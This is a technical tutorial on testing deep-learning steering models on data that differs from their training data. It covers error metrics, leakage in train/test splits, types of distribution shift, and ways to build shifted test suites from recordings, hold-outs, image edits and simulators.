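# Testing deep learning driving models on data unlike their training data

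## What a test on shifted data asks of a driving model

A deep learning driving model is a neural network that turns sensor readings, usually camera images, into driving commands. Engineers train it by recording people driving and adjusting the network until its commands match the drivers'. The recordings cover only some roads, weather and light, and the trained model then drives in other conditions. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use. Data that follow the training distribution are *in-distribution*, and data that follow a different one are *shifted*. A test on shifted data measures how well the model works outside the conditions its engineers recorded. The difference between the model's scores on in-distribution and shifted data is the *generalisation gap*.

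### A network that steers

The simplest driving models control only the steering. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known one, DAVE-2, which the team built at the chip maker NVIDIA. Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a computer logged the human driver's steering. Each training example pairs a single frame with the number 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite, so 1/r is zero. The sign of 1/r gives the direction of a turn, negative for left and positive for right. The team collected about 72 hours of driving, most of it in central New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, rain, fog and snow.

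DAVE-2 is a convolutional network with nine layers. The first rescales the pixel values. Five convolutional layers then slide small filters across the image and respond to local patterns, such as the edge of a road. Three fully connected layers combine those responses into one number, the steering command. The network has about 250,000 adjustable weights. During training, the network computes a command for a frame, the software compares that command with the driver's, and an algorithm called backpropagation changes each weight slightly to reduce the squared difference. The driver's steering is the only label, and nobody marks lanes or kerbs in the images.

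Bojarski and colleagues also altered the data before training. Human drivers seldom drift towards the verge, so the recordings held few examples of how to recover. The team therefore added shifted and rotated images, with labels that would return the car to its proper position in two seconds. They also raised the share of frames showing curves, because a network trained on the raw mix would be biased towards driving straight. As a result, DAVE-2's training distribution did not match any real road, including the New Jersey roads where the data was recorded.

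### Scoring the steering

To test such a model on recorded video, a tester compares its angle for each frame with the human driver's angle for the same frame. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, use the two common averages. For n frames, with human angle θ and predicted angle θ̂, the mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are

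$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\theta_i - \hat\theta_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\theta_i - \hat\theta_i)^2}$$

Take five invented frames from a drive that ends in a sharp bend:

| Frame | Human angle | Model's angle | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2° | 2° | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1° | −2° | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5° | 4° | 1 | 1 |
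| 5 | 20° | 13° | 7 | 49 |

The absolute errors add up to 10, so the MAE is 2°. The squared errors add up to 52, so the RMSE is √10.4, or about 3.2°. A model that was wrong by 2° on every frame would have the same MAE but an RMSE of only 2°. Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer (2017), in *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies*, preferred RMSE because one large steering error is worse than several small ones. A tester can also set a threshold and count the frames with larger errors as *failures*. With a threshold of 5°, only frame 5 is a failure, so the *failure rate* is 20 per cent.

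Both averages can make a model look better than it is, because most driving is nearly straight. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) used simulated training drives collected with a balance of left turns, right turns and straight runs, but straight driving still made up 89 per cent of the examples. Suppose a test set has 90 straight frames and 10 frames of a bend that needs 10° of steering. A model that always outputs zero would leave the road at the first bend, but its MAE on this test set is only 1°.

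A steering error is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it refers to the angle of the steering wheel or of the road wheels. Eraqi and colleagues point out that a car's steering wheel turns 12 to 20 times as far as its road wheels, so an error of 20° at the steering wheel is between 1° and 1.7° at the road wheels.

### Why a random split of one recording is a weak test

Developers keep part of their data out of training so that they can test on it. If the data are video, choosing the test frames at random makes the test too easy. Bojarski and colleagues sampled their video at 10 frames per second, because frames any closer together were too alike to add much. Even at that rate, a car travelling at 54 km/h moves only 1.5 metres between frames. If 30 per cent of frames are set aside at random, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also set aside is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per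 cent. The other 91 per cent of test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set, with nearly the same view and steering angle. A program that stored the training frames and returned the angle of the closest match would therefore score very well.

Eraqi and colleagues held out whole video files for testing. They objected that earlier work had taken random chunks from each video of a public dataset, which made steering prediction "a much easier problem". Maqueda, Loquercio and colleagues (2018), in *Event-based Vision meets Deep Learning on Steering Prediction for Self-driving Cars*, cut their recordings into alternating blocks, 40 seconds for training and 20 for testing. This removes most of the test frames that nearly duplicate training frames, but a 20-second block at 54 km/h covers only 300 metres of road, with training data from the same drive at either end.

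The mistake still occurs in industry. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a car maker. One recalled pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them randomly, 70 to 30. Another became suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in situations for which the team had little data. Those who had encountered the problem in industry said they caught it during feasibility or pilot work, well before production. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common the error is, but they show that experienced people make it.

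Splitting by time is better than splitting at random, but perhaps not by much. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three ways of splitting the same data, using one network design on an image task outside driving. Image fidelity was 17.65 dB for a random split of frames, 17.28 dB when the test frames came from a later part of the same scenes, and 16.16 dB on scenes absent from training. The split by time thus removed only about a quarter of the amount by which the random split overstated performance on new scenes.

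Places stay the same from one day to the next, so a new drive can still pass through streets used in training. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined nuScenes, a widely used set of drives in Boston and Singapore whose standard split never divides a driving sequence between training and validation. About 80 per cent of its validation samples still lay within 5 metres of a training sample, because the cars had driven the same streets repeatedly. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same kind of overlap in the driving benchmark NAVSIM, where 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model twice, once on the original split and once on a split that keeps whole districts apart, and tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three models with cameras or other sensors scored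 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had never trained at those places. A baseline without sensors, which cannot recognise a street, lost 1.5 points. For one model, the gap was 6.9 points in scenes where a drive from the original training set had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points in the others. Since both versions were tested on identical scenes, memorisation of the places is the most likely explanation.

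A test score therefore means little unless the reader knows how the test data were separated from the training data. *Mind the Privileged-to-Camera Gap* (2026) is unusually precise about its split, which separates routes but not towns, weather or simulators, so its results concern new routes within one simulated world. Kieto held out the last 30 per cent of each recording and treated the score only as a check on fitting, because the held-out frames were new but came from routes the model had trained on.

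### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for a camera frame and y for the correct steering angle. The data then have a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Each type of shift changes one of these factors.

In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct steering angle for a bend is the same at night as at noon, but the pixels are different. Covariate shift would not affect a perfect driver, but a network loses accuracy because it has fitted the relation between frame and angle only for frames like those in its training data.

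In *label shift*, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, sharp turns go from rare to frequent when a model trained mostly on motorways is tested on a mountain road of similar appearance. Label shift can change the average error even when the model handles every kind of case as before. Suppose the error is 1° on straight road and 6° in sharp turns. The MAE is then 1.25° with 5 per cent sharp turns and 2.5° with 30 per cent. DAVE-2 had label shift from the start because its engineers deliberately over-represented curves in the training data.

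In *concept shift*, p(y | x) changes, so the same frame calls for a different steering angle. For example, a driver in the middle of an empty, unmarked road should steer right in Boston but left in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. If something in the frame identifies the country, a model could in principle learn both rules, and the shift is then closer to covariate shift. The test equipment can also cause concept shift. If the training car's steering wheel turns 12 times as far as its road wheels and the test car's turns 20 times as far, the same bend has a label about 1.7 times as large in the test recordings. The tester would then record errors unrelated to how well the model interprets the road. Labels in the form 1/r avoid this, which is why Bojarski and colleagues chose them.

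Real changes in environment tend to mix these types. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl trained steering models on 27,046 images released by the online school Udacity and tested them on 55,262 images from a separate collection. The test images differed from the training images in both appearance and the distribution of steering angles. A single error figure from such a test cannot show how much of the drop in performance came from each change.

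### Generalisation, corruption and attack

Testers also differ in what they want to find out. Byun and colleagues separate three properties that earlier work on testing neural networks had often treated as one. Their definitions use exact agreement between outputs, but for steering it makes sense to allow a tolerance τ. Let f(x) be the model's steering angle for frame x.

*Generalisation* to an environment with distribution D is the probability that the model is right on a frame and label drawn from it:

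$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(|f(x)-y|\le\tau\big)$$

*Corruption robustness* is the probability that the output stays put when an ordinary disturbance c, such as blur or a change in brightness, alters the frame. C is the distribution of such disturbances:

$$P_{x\sim D,\;c\sim C}\big(|f(c(x))-f(x)|\le\tau\big)$$

*Adversarial robustness* concerns the worst case. No change to the frame smaller than a limit δ, however carefully an attacker designs it, may move the output by more than τ:

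$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le\tau \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\delta$$

The formulas show why a model can have one of these properties without having another. Both robustness conditions compare the model's outputs with each other and don't use the correct angle y, so a model that always steers straight ahead meets them perfectly but cannot drive. Generalisation is an average over the frames that the environment produces, and an attacker's altered frames have almost no weight in that average. A model can therefore do well in a new city and still swerve when someone sticks an adversarial pattern on a road sign.

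Corruption tests come closer to the problem of a new environment. Byun and colleagues count corruption robustness as a special case of generalisation, since a real environment contains blur and noise at their natural frequency. But blurring a frame of a New Jersey road does not add a tram or an unfamiliar junction to it. In image classification, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared models by how far their accuracy on naturally shifted images exceeded what their ordinary accuracy would predict. This advantage was largely uncorrelated with robustness to artificial corruptions or adversarial attacks, although on two of the natural test sets its correlation with corruption robustness reached 0.61 and 0.52. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions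 predict natural robustness much better than others. A well-chosen set of corruptions may therefore give a quick early warning, but it cannot replace data from the new environment, and neither paper tested steering.

### Two questions for a shifted test suite

A *test suite* is a set of inputs, paired with their correct outputs, that a tester runs the model on. A *master suite* is a large pool of these tests, from which researchers draw many smaller suites to compare ways of choosing tests. Byun and colleagues used the 55,262 Udacity images as their master suite.

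An *offline* test runs the model on recorded frames and compares its steering angles with the human driver's, as in the five-frame example. In a *closed-loop* test, the model's commands control a vehicle, nearly always a simulated one, and so determine the next frame. Small errors can then add up until the car leaves its lane, a failure that an offline test cannot detect.

The plainest question to put to a shifted suite is whether the model holds up in the new environment. A good score on familiar data is a poor guide to the answer, as the three Udacity models of Byun and colleagues show. The figures are mean absolute errors, in the units of the dataset's steering labels:

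| Network | Validation data | Separately collected data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 0.0102 | 0.0959 |
| LeNet | 0.0272 | 0.0610 |
| Network-in-Network | 0.0614 | 0.0504 |

The ranking of the three models reverses on the new data. ResNet-32 had the smallest error on validation data but the largest on the new data, more than nine times its validation error. Choosing a model by validation score would therefore have selected the worst of the three for the new environment. Network-in-Network's error was slightly lower on the new data, but this does not mean that it steers better there, since a different mix of bends could produce the same figure.

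Shifted data may also change which tests look worth running. Labelling and inspecting frames costs money, so testers use rules to pick a few thousand from a large pool. Some rules select for *coverage*, the share of a model's internal states or of its input range that a suite reaches. Others select for *surprise*, the distance of the model's internal response from its responses to the training data. Byun and colleagues found that the rules that caught the most failures on the Udacity images were not the ones that did best on two image-classification tasks. They suggest this was because the driving pool came from a different environment than the training data, which favoured rules that select novel inputs. If they are right, a rule's good results can depend on the pool researchers tried it on, and the rule may do no better than random choice on another.

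## Building a test suite that stands for a new environment

Before collecting any frames, the tester has to decide which environment the suite will stand for. "A new city" or "poor light" is too vague, because two people could record very different drives under either description. Engineers call the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself its *operational design domain*. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual conditions: road type, geographic area, speed range, weather and time of day. The tester can mark each as changed or unchanged from the training data.

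The tester also needs a separate list of what stays fixed. It covers equipment, such as the camera's position and lens, how the software crops the image, and the unit of the steering label. It also covers driving conditions, such as the side of the road and the grip of the tyres. Baresi and colleagues left snow and rain out of their experiments because a car on snow may need a different steering angle for the same bend. Any difference missing from both lists still affects the model's error, and the tester will wrongly attribute that effect to the environment.

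Testers can build the suite in several ways, including making new recordings and using simulators. Recordings provide real images but little control over what changes, whereas simulators provide almost full control but produce artificial images.

### Recording new drives

The most direct method is to drive in the new environment. The tester fits a car with a camera and a device that logs the steering, picks routes that the training cars never drove, waits for the right conditions, and matches each frame to the steering angle recorded at the same instant. As in training, the human driver's steering is the label. The drawback is the time spent driving and waiting.

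Udacity published recordings of two drives made on 20 October 2016, which follow El Camino Real from its office to San Francisco and back. They total 3 hours and 24 minutes and take up 30 gigabytes. The drives run from 13:46 to 17:12, although Udacity calls them afternoon and evening drives. The sun sets in San Francisco at about 18:25 on that date, so the recordings include no driving at dusk. The driver tried to stay in one lane, but obstacles and construction sometimes forced a lane change. During a lane change on a straight road, the recorded steering angle is not zero, so the test records an error even for a model that correctly stays in its lane.

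Udacity also used El Camino Real for the tests in its public steering challenge and recorded training data there. A model from that challenge may therefore have been trained on the same street, in which case these drives would differ from its training data in date but not in location.

Sully Chen's California recordings are a bigger change for a model trained on Udacity's data. One set has about 63,000 images and another about 45,500, all from around Rancho Palos Verdes and San Pedro, on the coast near Los Angeles. Each image in the larger set has a time stamp, so a tester can select frames by hour. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Chen's recordings as a natural shift for Udacity-trained models. Byun and colleagues also drew their master suite from a separate collection.

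Independent recordings typically differ in equipment as well as environment. Udacity's drives and Chen's differ in place, car and camera, so nobody can trace a rise in error to one of them. The way the label is measured also varies. Pugeault's *DIPLECS Autonomous Driving Datasets (2015)* contains about half an hour of driving in the Surrey countryside, with steering angles that software estimated by tracking markers on the steering wheel. Any tracking error is therefore counted as an error by the model.

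Udacity's *Challenges 2 & 3* training data comes with a notice that the left and centre cameras were accidentally swapped. A tester who missed the notice would feed the model the view from the left camera. The car would seem to be too far left, and the model would steer right on a straight road. The best protection is to record a familiar route with the new equipment as well. If the model's error is already high there, the equipment is probably the cause.

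### Holding out a city, a season or a time of day

A team with a large collection of driving recordings can create a new environment by leaving some of them out of training. It removes every drive from one city or season, trains on the rest, and tests on the drives it removed. The same fleet usually recorded everything, so the cameras and the labeling method stay the same. The labels are the recorded human driving.

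A hold-out test requires no new driving, but it does require a training run. If the model that will go on the road is trained on all the data, it will also differ from the model tested. The test therefore measures how well a design and training method carry over to a new place, and only indirectly how well the finished product does.

*CityGen* (2026) divides nuScenes by city. It trains one model on all the Singapore scenes and tests it on all the Boston scenes, and it trains a second model on both cities as an approximate upper bound. The comparison is useful, but the second model has seen more data as well as scenes from Boston. Training it on the same number of frames as the first would separate the two effects.

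*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) goes the other way. It trains SparseDrive, a network that plans the car's path from camera images, on Boston alone and tests it in three districts of Singapore:

| Test location | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.51 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.45 |
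| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.10 |

Path error rises by at least 70 per cent in every district, but the collision rate in Holland Village is five times that in Queenstown, so a single held-out district would have given a misleading picture of Singapore. Traffic also keeps left in Singapore, so the move from Boston changes more than the scenery. If the Boston test scenes come from the standard split, they overlap with places in the training data, which makes the Boston results look better than they should.

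A team can also hold out districts within each city, as Poh and colleagues did for NAVSIM. They assigned whole regions to training, validation or testing, and made sure that each set had its share of intersections, roundabouts and drop-off zones. Only 0.2 per cent of test scenes then lay within 4 metres of a training scene. But moving whole regions also changed the mix of cities, raising Las Vegas's share of the test set from 33.5 to 55.6 per cent. When Poh and colleagues scored each model on the test set of its own split, the baseline without sensors did 2.3 points better on the new split. That baseline has no input for recognising a location, so its gain came from the change in composition alone. Hold-outs typically have this problem, and the remedy is to compare models on the same scenes.

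Their results also suggest how wide a gap to leave between training and test routes. The benefit of having trained at a place was largest within 2 metres of the earlier drive and indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres. A 5-metre gap is enough to stop a model from recognising the exact spot, but it doesn't make the next street a new kind of environment.

Researchers disagree about how much a planner's score drops in a city held out of its training data. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, argue that planning models do not overfit to locations. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data of a planner called DrivoR and found no drop on a benchmark that partly uses re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the hold-out with two other planners on recorded scenes, and both lost about 11 points out of 100 in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities.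 A baseline without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so part of the drop probably comes from not training on the city's typical manoeuvres rather than from not training on its streets. The two experiments used different planners and scenes, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Holding out a season or a time of day works the same way but leaves the model on familiar streets, which helps if the tester wants to study light or foliage alone. A suite for a new city in winter has to hold out both the city's streets and the season.

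### Resampling the steering angles

If the new environment differs mainly in how often the road bends, the tester can build the suite from existing recordings with a short script. The tester sorts the frames into bins by steering angle, chooses each bin's share of the suite, and draws frames at random from each bin to match. The frames keep their original labels, and the look of the frames within each bin stays the same.

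Zhang and colleagues rebalanced Udacity's frames, most of which show nearly straight driving. They took 40 per cent of their sample from sharper left turns, 40 per cent from sharper right turns and 20 per cent from the range between. The boundary on each side was a label of 0.2, which equals 5° because Udacity's labels are the steering angle divided by 25.

The most common problem is a shortage of turns. Suppose a pool has 10,000 frames and 500 of them, or 5 per cent, show steering angles beyond 5°. A suite with 80 per cent turns can then have at most 625 frames without repeating any. If the camera records 10 frames per second and each bend lasts five seconds, the 500 frames come from only ten bends, and the suite would mostly measure the model's performance on those bends.

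Weighting the errors avoids throwing frames away. If p is a bin's share of the pool and q its share in the new environment, each frame in the bin gets the weight w = q/p, and the mean absolute error becomes

$$\text{MAE}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,|\theta_i-\hat\theta_i|}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the earlier label-shift example, where sharp turns rise from 5 to 30 per cent of frames, each sharp-turn frame gets a weight of 6 and each straight frame about 0.74. The weighted average is 2.5°, the same as on a real suite with that mix. But weighting adds no new bends, so the average depends even more on the ten in the pool.

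Resampling single frames also fails for models that use several frames at once, so the tester has to resample whole clips for these models. Among the entries in the Udacity challenge, for example, Rambo uses the differences between three consecutive images, and Chauffeur uses features from the previous 100 images.

### Altering recorded images

Another option is to keep the recorded drive and change how it looks. DeepTest, a tool by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), introduced this approach for steering models. It could change an image's brightness or contrast, blur, shift, scale, shear or rotate the image, or add fog or rain with Photoshop filters. Each simple change came in several strengths, such as rotations from 3° to 30° in steps of 3°. DeepTest also searched for combinations of changes that activated more of the network's neurons.

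The method rests on a rule about labels. Fog or a slight blur should not change the correct steering angle, so the human angle for the original frame can serve for the altered one. A rule of this kind, which links the correct outputs for related inputs, is a *metamorphic relation*. Since a driver can steer safely at slightly different angles, Tian and colleagues allowed some slack. With human angle θ and the model's angle θ′ on the altered frame, DeepTest reported an error when

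$$(\theta-\theta')^2 > \lambda\,\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance.

The label rule fails when the alteration is too strong. If an image is rotated by 30°, the correct steering angle depends on what the image shows, so it can't be copied from the original. Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors from a simple change only if the model's mean squared error on the altered images stayed within a margin of its error on the originals. This filter removes many false alarms, but it would also discard a harmless-looking change that made the model fail nearly everywhere, because such a change would raise the average error. They did not apply the filter to fog, rain or combined changes.

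Tian and colleagues tested Rambo, Chauffeur and a third challenge entry called Epoch. With the tolerance λ set to 5, they counted 6,339 errors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 from combined changes and 330 from simple ones. Rambo made 4,112 of the errors in fog. The counts for simple changes and rain depend much more on the tolerance than those for fog and combined changes. Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, errors from simple changes fell from 23,391 to 3 and errors in rain from 6,133 to 63, while errors in fog fell only from 9,018 to 2,801 and errors from combined changes from 1,148 to 597. The team also checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms.

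Ready-made filters have since made such suites easy to produce. Zhang and colleagues altered Udacity frames with a package of 15 common corruptions, including blur, noise and weather effects. Filters preserve the road layout, so they suit changes of light or image quality, but they cannot add the buildings and traffic of another city.

### Editing with diffusion models

Generative models can change much more of the scene. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it step by step to make an image, usually guided by a written description. Baresi and colleagues used such models to add conditions that a driving simulator's designers had not built. The simulator still moved the car and detected crashes, but the driving model received edited images.

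The study compared three editing strategies. In *instruction-editing*, a model called InstructPix2Pix receives the image and a command such as "change season to autumn", and can redraw any part of the picture, including the road. In *inpainting*, the simulator marks the road pixels and Stable Diffusion repaints everything else. *Inpainting with refinement* then adds some noise to the inpainted picture and removes it with ControlNet, which follows the edges in the original image. This makes the road match its new surroundings better, but the road can move slightly.

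An edit that bends the road would make the test invalid, so the software checked each edited image. A segmentation network marked the road in the original and edited images, and the software scored the similarity of the two shapes from 0 to 1. It discarded any image that scored below 0.9 and made another. The researchers chose this limit using 150 simulator images, sorted by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. The check rejected about 48 per cent of the instruction-edited images, 12 per cent of the refined ones and under 1 per cent of the inpainted ones.

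To find out whether the check could be trusted, the team showed people 108 pairs of original and edited images. Half had passed and half had failed. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the edit | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the edit | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report 3 per cent false positives, or 3 of all 87 pairs. The error rate among accepted images matters more to a tester, because only those images enter the suite. Of the 51 accepted, 3 were wrong, or about 6 per cent. The check also rejected 16 good images, but this only wasted time.

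Diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds to edit each image, and consecutive frames could look quite different. The team therefore trained a smaller network, CycleGAN, to imitate the edits for each condition, using 2,000 pairs of images. CycleGAN took 12 milliseconds per image. A test run that took 15.7 minutes without editing took 16.0 minutes with CycleGAN, compared with 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models.

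The researchers drew up 52 conditions, among them dusk, night and a dozen named cities, and chose nine for driving. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were close to the training data. Autumn, desert and winter were further away, and dust storm, forest and night furthest. Four lane-keeping models drove in every condition under every strategy, which makes 108 runs. They were DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer model built on a vision transformer, a network that relates all parts of the image to one another. Leaving the lane or hitting something counted as a failure. Added up over the four models, the failures were:

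| Editing strategy | Close to training data | Further away | Furthest away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The edited conditions exposed 600 failures in total, compared with 31 in the simulator's own conditions. In the worst case, failures affected 87.5 per cent of the track's sectors, against 17.5 per cent for the simulator's conditions.

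Instruction-editing produced 411 of the 600 failures, and people rated its images as less realistic than those of the other two strategies. For the same nine conditions, DAVE-2 failed 107 times on instruction-edited images but only 4 times on refined ones. Many of the 411 failures may therefore be caused by odd-looking images that no camera would produce, a possibility Baresi and colleagues also raise. The refined images give a more believable estimate of how a real change of scenery would affect driving.

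Some evidence suggests that the edits capture something useful. After further training that included edited images, the models failed 35 per cent less often on average in the simulator's own conditions, which CycleGAN had not altered. The extra training alone might explain part of that improvement.

The team also tried the method in CARLA, a more detailed simulator with city traffic. They tested InterFuser, which uses three cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The edits now had to preserve pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights as well as the road. Across ten scenarios, InterFuser ran no red lights and hit nothing with the original images, but ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with the edited ones. The red-light violations are harder to interpret than the collisions because the check compares the shape and position of a traffic light but not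 which lamp is lit, so an edit could dim the red lamp and still pass.

### Building new scenes in a simulator

With a simulator, the tester chooses the road layout, the position of the sun, the weather, and the other road users and what they do. Everything the tester does not change stays fixed, including the camera lens, so the tester can run the same route at noon and again at dusk for a paired comparison.

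A person or a program can supply the steering labels. In Udacity's simulator, users steer a car around a track to collect images and steering angles (Campus Technology, *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code*, 2017). For Bench2Drive, a benchmark in CARLA, a driving program with access to the simulator's internal state collected the training data in 12 towns and 23 weather conditions. Such a program is consistent, but it may react to a cyclist the camera cannot see yet, which creates a label that no camera-based model could produce. A closed-loop test avoids this problem because it counts collisions and lane departures, which requires no steering labels.

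Simulators are most valuable when the new environment differs in its traffic. Löwens and colleagues tested how well a planner could drive without seeing the traffic by replacing its camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. On NAVSIM, which scores four seconds of planned driving from a recorded moment, this planner scored 91.1 points, compared with 93.7 for the version with cameras. It did much worse in Bench2Drive, where 220 routes place the car in 44 kinds of interactive situation. A high score on recorded scenes can therefore be weak evidence that a model reacts to other road users.

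Standard scenes take few resources to run, but adding a new town or a new kind of lighting takes skilled development work. An alternative is to rebuild recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes, which Poh and colleagues estimate takes one to two hours per scene for NAVSIM. A thousand scenes would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours of computing.

The usual problem with a simulated test suite is that its images do not look like camera images. A model trained on real roads is then tested under two shifts at once, one to the new environment and one to the simulator. The tester should first run the model in a simulated copy of its training conditions. If it can't drive there, the tester can't attribute its failures at simulated dusk to the dusk.

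### A worked plan: from sunny suburbs to a city at dusk

Suppose a steering model has learned from sunny suburban drives and must now work at dusk in a dense city. The description of the new environment might specify dry streets in the city centre, a speed limit of 50 km/h, and a period from 10 minutes before sunset to 30 minutes after. The light, surroundings, traffic and mix of steering angles all change. The car, camera, image crop, side of the road and steering scale stay fixed.

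Two large changes happen together here, so a suite of city dusk drives alone could not separate them. The tester should record four sets with the same car: suburb by day, suburb at dusk, city by day and city at dusk. All four need streets at least 5 metres from any training route. If the suburban daytime drives repeat training streets, the gap will look larger than it is. Invented errors show how to read the result:

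| Mean absolute error | Day | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 1.5° | 2.1° |
| City | 2.6° | 4.4° |

Dusk alone adds 0.6° and the city alone adds 1.1°. If the two effects added up, the error in the city at dusk would be 3.2°. The actual error is 1.2° higher, and this excess appears only when the two conditions are combined, perhaps because headlights and shop windows matter little by day. More suburban dusk drives in the training data would not remove it.

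Each evening has 40 minutes of the right light. At an average of 20 km/h, the car covers about 13 km in that time, and saving one frame every 10 metres gives about 1,300 frames. Spacing the frames by distance rather than time keeps a long wait at a red light from filling the suite with copies of one view.

City driving also creates a label problem that was mostly hidden in the suburbs. At a junction, turning left, turning right and going straight on can all be correct for the same frame. A model that receives no route instruction has no input that indicates which one the driver chose, so its test suite has to exclude frames of turns at junctions. Lane changes around parked vans should go into a separate list, because the driver's steering angle is correct but waiting behind the van would be too.

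The four sets will have different shares of bends, so weighting them to a common mix of steering angles makes the comparison in the table fair. The unweighted error for the city at dusk is also worth reporting, since it reflects the mix of steering angles the car will meet there.

Testing on edited images can reveal problems at dusk before anyone records evening drives. The tester turns suburban daytime frames into dusk and keeps those that pass the road check. Inpainting with refinement suits this edit because it can darken both the road and the sky, whereas plain inpainting leaves the road pixels unchanged and would put a sunlit road under a dark sky. Neither method can turn a suburb into a dense city, since the preserved road would still have suburban width and junctions. The tester needs real drives for city scenes, and a simulator for events too dangerous to stage, such as a pedestrian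 stepping out between parked cars.

Finally, the familiar and shifted frames should be kept in separate suites for this plan. Suppose one model fails on 4 per cent of familiar frames and 20 per cent of shifted ones, and another fails on 11 and 13 per cent. On a suite with equal numbers of familiar and shifted frames, both have a failure rate of 12 per cent, although the first is worse at dusk in the city. The tester can still combine separate scores later in any proportion. If a tenth of the first model's driving will be in the city at dusk, its expected failure rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20, or 5.6 per cent.

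A mixed pool is suitable for studying how to choose tests, since a car on the road also collects familiar and unfamiliar frames together. For such a study, Zhang and colleagues built their shifted pools from half original and half shifted data. Researchers who do the same should tag each frame with its origin so they can tell whether a selection rule selected frames that expose the model's weak points or merely picked out the unfamiliar half.

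## Checking the suite's labels, its distance from the training data and its sample size

A model that generalises well can still have a high error on a new suite. The new recordings may use a different steering scale, or an edited image may show a different bend from the original. Even when the labels and images are correct, the suite may contain too few drives to support a conclusion. The tester can check for these problems before scoring a model.

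### Matching the labels

Driving datasets differ in the units and signs they use for steering. Bojarski and colleagues stored 1/r, where r is the turning radius, with left turns negative. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the manual for its driving software, specifies radians with left turns positive and lists separate signals for the road wheels and the steering wheel. The nuScenes labels are also in radians with left positive, and *DataS^3* (2025) gives their range as −7.7 to 6.3. These must be steering wheel angles, since 7.7 radians is more than a full turn. *Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control* (2021) used recordings that store steering in thousandths of a radian, with left negative.

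The table shows the label each convention gives to the same left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres. The labels are for a car with a wheelbase (the distance between the axles) of 2.7 metres and a steering ratio of 16, meaning the steering wheel turns 16 times as far as the road wheels.

| Convention | Stored quantity | Label |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 1/r | −0.020 |
| DriveWorks, road wheels | Radians | 0.054 |
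| nuScenes | Radians at the steering wheel | 0.86 |
| *Incorporating Orientations* | Thousandths of a radian at the steering wheel | −864 |

A written description of the data may not be enough to tell which convention its labels use. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) describes Udacity's road labels as steering-wheel angles in radians. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) describes what appear to be the same labels as values of 1/r. The second description is probably a mistake, because it follows Bojarski and colleagues' account of DAVE-2 almost word for word. For the bend in the table, the two interpretations differ by a factor of 43.

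A reversed sign is harder to notice than a wrong unit, because it has no effect on straight road. If the labels have the wrong sign in a suite of 90 straight frames and 10 frames of a 10° bend, a perfect model has an error of 20° in the bend but a mean absolute error of 2° over all 100 frames. Looking at a few frames from a left-hand bend is enough to check the sign.

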